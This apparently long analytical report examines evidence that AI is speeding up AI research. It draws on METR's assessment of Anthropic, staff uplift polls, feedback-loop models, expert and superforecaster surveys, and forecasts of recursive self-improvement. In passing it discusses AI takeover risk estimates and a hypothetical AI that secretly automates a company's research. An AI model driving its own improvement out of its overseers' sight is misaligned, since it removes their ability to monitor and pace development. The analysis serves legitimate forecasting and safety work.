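The earlier pace was already fast by historical standards. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score from any developer grows almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's baseline begins only a month earlier, so Anthropic seems to have doubled a rate that had just doubled across the industry. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress by itself, so a doubling is not enough to show that AI is doing the research.

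### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but other causes remain possible, such as hiring, more compute for experiments and a run of good ideas. METR thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and less since then.

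Anthropic staff didn't agree on the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. The second account describes the feedback directly, but more experiments don't necessarily lead to better models.

The 80 per cent figure matters less than it seems to. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. If AI caused only half the increase, the factor is 1.5. If the pace has risen only 1.4 times, the lower estimate, and AI caused half the increase, the factor is 1.2. The choice of benchmark analysis therefore matters about as much as the share attributed to AI.

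So far AI has had this effect mainly by helping people. Bot Mutiny quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Both findings fit models in which the feedback builds up gradually, since a model in which it starts only at full automation would predict no effect yet.

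### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* covers the period just before METR arrived. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude has also improved very quickly at experiments with a fixed goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is, and that real training runs speed up far less.

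In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

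In the best-known result on Claude's research judgement, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic tested it on 129 moments picked because the researcher was about to go off course. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test can show that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that any of them has better judgement than the researchers.

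The measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 are more direct evidence of the feedback, because they include the share of AI research that Claude leads, which was 26 per cent. They also cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. The compute measurement overlaps with the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own figures for it.

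Besides its survey about trading headcount for better models, OpenAI has published a curve of its models' pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onward, in a November article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

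Loss falls over time at both companies, but it is a poor measure of the feedback. It falls with more training compute as well as with better algorithms, and it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Pachocki and Kaplan are mainly interested in loss as a possible basis for limits that companies would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

### What can lines of code show?

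In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa (2026) tried to work out by how much.

Kwa began with a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work. If researchers used to spend a share s of their time on coding, and now produce M times as much code with no help on anything else, their uplift is:

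U = M^s

If staff spend half their time on coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This version of the formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1. Nobody knows the true value, but Kwa found that it hardly affects the answer.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
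|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift stays so steady because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

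The figure is also evidence that other work does not strictly limit how much code is useful. If it did, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much as before. Kwa rules out values of σ below about 0.5, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and researchers to spend less than 17 per cent of their time on it.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the code increase from eight times to about 4.4 times, and the uplift to around 2. Researchers may also write code that barely helps their research,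 because it now takes little effort or because they enjoy it.

Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. His METR colleague Nate Rush thought he had put too much weight on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and Kwa's first formula gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush's numbers are guesses too, but plausible corrections like these can easily remove most of the effect. But the calculation also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

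A 2.8-fold uplift for researchers would make research less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold uplift makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold uplift. This helps explain how Anthropic could report a fourfold self-assessed uplift in March and still write in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress.

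### How reliable are researchers' own estimates?

The fourfold figure comes from 130 research staff, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without AI on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. METR's early-2025 trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Experienced open-source developers in the trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer.

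METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but ran into problems. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Kwa notes that many developers also preferred not to work without AI. METR thinks developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

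METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey behind it had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence about the model.

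In October, Anthropic staff reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa says the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Repeated polls could still show whether the speedup is growing if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, but the March and October polls used different methods, so even the rise from 4 times in March to 12 times in October is uncertain.

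### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found, a gain of about 9 per cent in research effort per ECI point when about 15 per cent is needed, comes from putting numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They set r at 1 and the response of capability to algorithms, measured in ECI points, at 6.5. On that scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition becomes:

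1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that uplift had grown from nothing to fourfold while the ECI rose by 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 16 gives 0.0866, or about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying 0.0866 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

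METR's later finding doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a loop with a strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress. At a strength of 0.56, one unit of progress from extra staff and chips leads to better AI, which produces another 0.56 units. Those lead to another 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3 units. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, overall progress in the model eventually becomes about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without help from AI.

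The extra progress depends on the company continuing to add staff and chips. If it stopped, a feedback loop weaker than 1 would have less and less to amplify, and progress would slow. Progress can therefore be twice as fast as before even if the feedback loop is only a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

This reconciliation is approximate, because the 2.3 is a long-run figure that the pace would approach gradually. It also treats uplift as applying to all research effort. If labour accounts for only a third of that effort, the loop's strength falls to about 0.19 and the long-run speed-up to 1.2. METR's central estimate would then suggest that the loop had become much stronger since March, or that AI had caused less of the acceleration than METR thought.

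The October polls give some reason to think the feedback has become stronger. If uplift rose from 4 to 12 in seven months, and the ECI kept rising at about 16 points every 13 months, each point added nearly 13 per cent to uplift. If the index rose faster, the gain per point would be smaller. The threshold is just as uncertain, since it falls from 15 to 13 per cent if r is 1.2 and rises to 19 per cent if r is 0.8. These data can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, but they make it less safe to assume that the company is far below it.

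### What if the acceleration compounds?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the uplift that its conclusion implies. Training compute was not growing faster, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before if they used to contribute half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

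Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of labour. Progress that is two to three times as fast therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Several months of faster progress will also have used up some of the easier improvements, so Cotra suggests that today's uplift may be about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

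Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 in Anthropic's polls. The agreement is only mild support, given METR's view of those polls and how much the calculation depends on the role of labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of a square root, the range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If labour accounts for a third of algorithmic research, the range becomes 8 to 27.

Better models will then speed up researchers further, which will bring still better models sooner. A naive extrapolation of this compounding reaches superintelligence within a year. An invented example shows how much the compounding matters. Suppose a company makes progress in one year that used to take two, and its pace doubles each time it makes that much progress. The next two years' worth takes six months and the two after that take three, so six years' worth takes 21 months. If the pace stays at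 twice the old rate, the same progress takes three years.

The weakest assumption is that uplift will grow fast enough. Cotra points out that faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. Uplift therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at double its earlier rate. If uplift stopped at tenfold, progress would gradually fall back towards that earlier rate. For progress to compound, uplift must rise even faster. Cunningham and colleagues tried to test this condition, and their March estimate does not meet it. Cotra's extrapolation also depends on METR's central estimate being about right and on AI being the main cause.

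Cotra does establish that a doubled pace, if AI caused it, would already be a very large change in how researchers work. Informed forecasters had not expected a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### When does Anthropic's policy count progress as dramatic?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises stronger precautions when AI reaches certain levels of capability. One of these levels is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches this level if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

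In its public August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but considered it "plausible" that the speed-up was already more than double. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought calling this about double would have been more informative than calling it less than double.

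METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

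The policy allows that, since expecting a doubling is enough. But METR's estimate would not necessarily satisfy the other half of the rule, because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, so a pace twice METR's baseline could be less than twice the policy's.

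The announcement is thus weaker evidence about the feedback in November 2026 than it first appears, and stronger evidence about what Anthropic expected next. The company had data on unreleased models and forecasts for later ones that outsiders lacked. As a listed company, it could also get into trouble for exaggerating its progress or failing to disclose a risk, so it had reason to be careful.

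## How do surveys and individual forecasters treat it?

Many forecasts of advanced AI have no feedback term. The best known is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, using comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to that done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

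In that projection, better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years or so, however capable AI has become by then. This is compatible with AI helping with research, because ideas get harder to find and a constant rate therefore takes more and more effort, part of which AI could supply. The implicit assumption is that AI's help will do no more than make up for harder ideas and slower hiring. Davidson's 2023 model drew on Cotra's work and added the missing feedback from AI capabilities to research progress.

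Straight-line extrapolations of time horizons make a similar assumption, that AI's contribution to research will grow just fast enough to offset whatever slows research down. The existing trend may already include some help from AI. Anthropic observes that the time horizon has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, AI could in 2026 do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

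Forecasters also have to decide which growth rate to extrapolate. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the time horizon historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135 days. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 42. Choosing the wrong rate can therefore make a two-year forecast wrong by a factor of about four, even without any feedback from AI progress to AI research.

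### A survey about threefold acceleration

Few surveys have asked about the feedback directly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes one that did, a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys expert opinion. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting competitions.

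Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would mean progress at least three times as fast. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought post-training enhancements were the most likely source of an acceleration, and neither expected growth in physical compute to speed up much.

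The groups then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI could outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' only to 20.5 per cent. Most of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable, rather than what would follow. Neither group thought such an AI would make a threefold acceleration likely. Experts put the chance above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted that the acceleration would happen even then.

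With 18 participants, one or two different answers could move these medians a lot. METR also found signs that some participants interpreted the question differently from others. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

The baseline also matters, because the industry's pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic appears to have doubled it again since. If benchmark scores track effective compute well, the company may already be progressing more than three times as fast as the industry did before the 2024 speedup. But the forecasters were asked about two full years at that pace, and the last period that counts begins in January 2027.

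### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked for the reasons behind such views. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

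Nearly all of the 25 participants accepted that AI could improve itself recursively, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. One company researcher expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing view" that someone will one day try self-improvement and get it to work.

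The main split was between companies and universities. Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. One of them suggested using METR's trend to "put it on a calendar", with perhaps five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. Academics more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student argued that AI might never learn to recognise a groundbreaking idea, because even experts can't reliably pick one out in advance.

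Each side explained the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and remembers decades of failed promises, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies need to impress investors. These explanations suggest that a survey's result will depend heavily on how many people from each group take part, though they don't show who is right.

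The sample can't show how common each view is, because most invitees declined and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues also made agreement easier by defining an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human intervention. Someone could expect that and still reject the faster-than-exponential growth in many takeoff models.

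Experts at a July 2025 workshop were similarly divided over how likely a rapid acceleration was. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still called automated research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

### A large panel with late dates

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists among its experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

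*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in November and December 2025. The institute designed the questions around the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, but it asked about signs of this feedback rather than its strength. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure by solving five of the 15 problems, though with so few problems luck could have played a part.

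The panel's other answers also suggest weak feedback. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That growth, about 17 per cent a year, is far too slow for a strong feedback loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips, unless AI takes over a much larger share of those data centres.

By spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society than they had nine months earlier, but they still put AGI decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

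The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the system must be commercially available, an AI that secretly automated all of a company's research would not count.

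A strict definition can't explain the panel's forecasts of time horizons. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete 90-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave it an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, but the two together imply that the next doubling would take roughly three years. Experts who expected this were forecasting a sharp slowdown, which goes much further than leaving feedback out of a forecast. Before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

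### Clark, Anthropic, Christiano and Patel

Some of the earliest dates come from individuals who give automated research a central role. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a "likely chance (60%+)" that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, he describes this as requiring a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He bases the forecast on public evidence, including a test in which AI systems improve small language models through further training. The best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by people.

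Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas. He argues that it may not need to, because AI mostly advances through the hard work of scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. If he is right, full automation could arrive with a fairly weak feedback loop. He expects uncreative AI to improve itself more slowly than AI with original ideas. His 60 per cent forecast is about what AI will be able to do and does not include an estimate of r.

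Clark and Marina Favaro's essay for Anthropic gives three scenarios without dates or probabilities. In the first, which they "don't believe" is likely, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. They say "we're likely heading into this scenario". In the third, which they call plausible, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly AI finds efficiencies. Anthropic had been more definite in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's official expectation that powerful AI would "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

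Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave an even earlier forecast in November 2026. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and that his reasons included METR's assessment and hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month. Christiano has long argued that takeoff will be continuous, which is consistent with this forecast because a continuous takeoff can still be very fast.

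Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, a few months later, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year" (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

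Patel's forecast depends heavily on the second step. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still called it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. His date therefore depends on automated research removing that weakness quickly.

### The sceptics

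Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI could transform the economy but doubts that software alone will do it soon. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026), Erdil called a "software-only singularity" perhaps "10-20% likely to happen over the next three years". He means a software intelligence explosion that runs for many orders of magnitude and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

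In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), Nathan Lambert argued that the competitive culture of the leading laboratories amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on time. This is a reason to discount some of the alarm among AI company staff. It is much weaker evidence about the self-improvement feedback itself, because those staff also see unreleased models and internal data.

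### How much of the disagreement is about the question?

Mowshowitz lists several events people may mean by a timeline, including AI reaching some capability, AI affecting the physical world, people no longer taking part in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The forecasts above also depend on different conditions.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
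|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | Two years of progress at three times the 2018–2023 pace | None | 20% before 2029 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI is on sale | It happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Clark | AI could build its successor without people | None | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | AI far better than people at almost everything | Developers don't slow down | About a third within a year |
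| Patel | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | None | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Software-only singularity | None | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only singularity | None | Over 50% within three years |

Clark and Erdil could both be right. Suppose AI has a 60 per cent chance of automating research by the end of 2028, and that an explosion then has a 20 per cent chance of following, the probability Davidson and Houlden gave for ten years' progress in one year. The combined chance is 12 per cent, which is within Erdil's range. Erdil would then be no more sceptical about the feedback than Davidson and Houlden, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously.

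Differing definitions don't fully explain some other disagreements. Christiano assigns a higher probability to superintelligence in one year than Erdil assigns to a software-only singularity in three. The institute's median expert put a 25 per cent chance on AGI by 2039, assuming it comes this century, or about 20 per cent without that assumption. Patel expects something at least as capable by 2030. Panel members might take a year or two to agree that AGI had arrived, but that would explain only part of the nine-year gap.

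Forecasters who expect strong feedback put automated research and broad automation close together, so their date for one closely predicts their date for the other. Those who expect weak feedback may put them decades apart. Asking each forecaster for both dates, and for the probability of a given acceleration once research is automated, would show where they disagree.

### What Todd found when he scored the forecasts

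In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

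| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
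| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's revenue forecast for 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. Forecasters can also expect progress too soon and then overcorrect. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, saw reasonable arguments that AI might soon manage eight-hour tasks. When it hadn't by August, he concluded that AGI before 2029 was "substantially less likely", shortly before progress sped up. In February 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative".

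Todd attributes his forecasting errors mostly to two mistakes other than leaving out the feedback. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. After a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, a score of 10 per cent is more likely to be followed by 20 than by 12. He gave too little weight to further acceleration as well, but his forecasts improved once he had corrected the first two mistakes.

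The timing supports him. AI had passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecast for FrontierMath by the end of 2025, when METR thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration still had causes other than AI. Time horizons are another example. They were an hour and a half in April 2026, and extending the four-month doubling time gives six hours by the end of the year, with no feedback term. Todd had forecast six hours and considered it on track in October, while the median expert had expected 3.4 hours.

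The misses are also less independent than they look. Many of the benchmarks test related skills on the same few models, so one unexpectedly good generation of AI can make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. The misses are good evidence that forecasters should stop assuming a return to the slower trend from before 2024, but much weaker evidence about whether progress will exceed the faster trend since then.

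Including the feedback didn't guarantee accuracy either. *AI 2027* relied on it heavily and was among the most accurate forecasts Todd considered. But its forecasters' later models, which also included the feedback, assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's findings in November.

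## Do rising benchmark scores lead to broad automation?

An accurate forecast of benchmark scores can still lead to a badly wrong forecast about the economy. AI companies could automate their own research and speed it up enormously without much change in hospitals, law firms or factories, because the feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve AI algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow AI capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration stays the same, except that the feedback loop runs only through narrow capabilities.

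A software intelligence explosion doesn't require broad capability, so it could leave few traces in economic statistics, at least at first. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat weak productivity growth as evidence that the self-improvement feedback is weak.

### When would a narrow acceleration become a broad one?

Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving it. Its growth rate is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by ε, the percentage gain in broad capability from one per cent better algorithms. If ε falls as algorithms improve, it must fall more slowly than the growth rate of efficiency rises. This adds a term to the condition:

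self-feedback + narrow capability loop + (d log ε / d log A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and the new term, which economists call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in ε when A rises by one per cent. It is zero if better algorithms always improve broad capability to the same extent, and negative if they help less and less.

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but ε falls by 0.3 per cent for each one per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The total is then 0.9. When algorithms are ten times as efficient, their growth rate is about 1.6 times its original level, but each one per cent improvement raises broad capability by only half as much. Broad capability therefore grows at about 80 per cent of its original rate. If ε started at 1 and the pattern never changed, broad capability would stay below about 28 times its starting level,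 however efficient algorithms became.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ε could fall if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds it back in other practical work. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that the equivalent term for overall capability is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is weak evidence about broad capability because, as Naam points out, benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

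The money loop would also add little to a purely narrow acceleration, since AI companies earn revenue from what customers can do with their AI systems. If AI capability had no effect on economic output, every loop through revenue would drop out of the model. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list research-specific capabilities among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

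### Why checkable tasks may run ahead

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. They think an acceleration could plausibly extend to many tasks whose results are easy to check, including algorithm design and much of mathematics and programming.

Such tasks suit the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A program can time a piece of code or check a formal proof quickly, so a company can run a huge number of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task that is much harder to train models on this way. It may take months to find out whether the choice was good,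 and experts may still disagree. Ord thinks performance on tasks without a clear score might level off even if AI had unlimited compute.

Progress could therefore be very uneven, with AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles and discovering new materials while messier fields change slowly. AI's run of mathematical results in autumn 2026 fits the first half of that description.

Gains in checkable work could still spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while searching for ways to raise its benchmark scores, discovers a method that lets a model learn from very little data and update while people are using it. Such a model might learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does, instead of from thousands of scored attempts.

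Whether AI finds such a method depends partly on how easy the method is to test. Researchers can test data efficiency fairly easily by training a model on a tenth of the usual data and comparing its scores. Learning on the job is harder to test because the experiment may take months and the results may depend on the workplace. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI agents might be good at routine improvements but bad at breakthroughs of this kind.

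### What would an infinite time horizon mean?

Some forecasts use METR's time horizon to link benchmarks to broad automation. The AI Futures Project expects the horizon to become infinite eventually, but Ord argues that this would be a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

He compares the time horizon to mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and q is its chance of getting through an hour without one, then it succeeds half the time on tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(q) hours long.

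| Chance of getting through each hour | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
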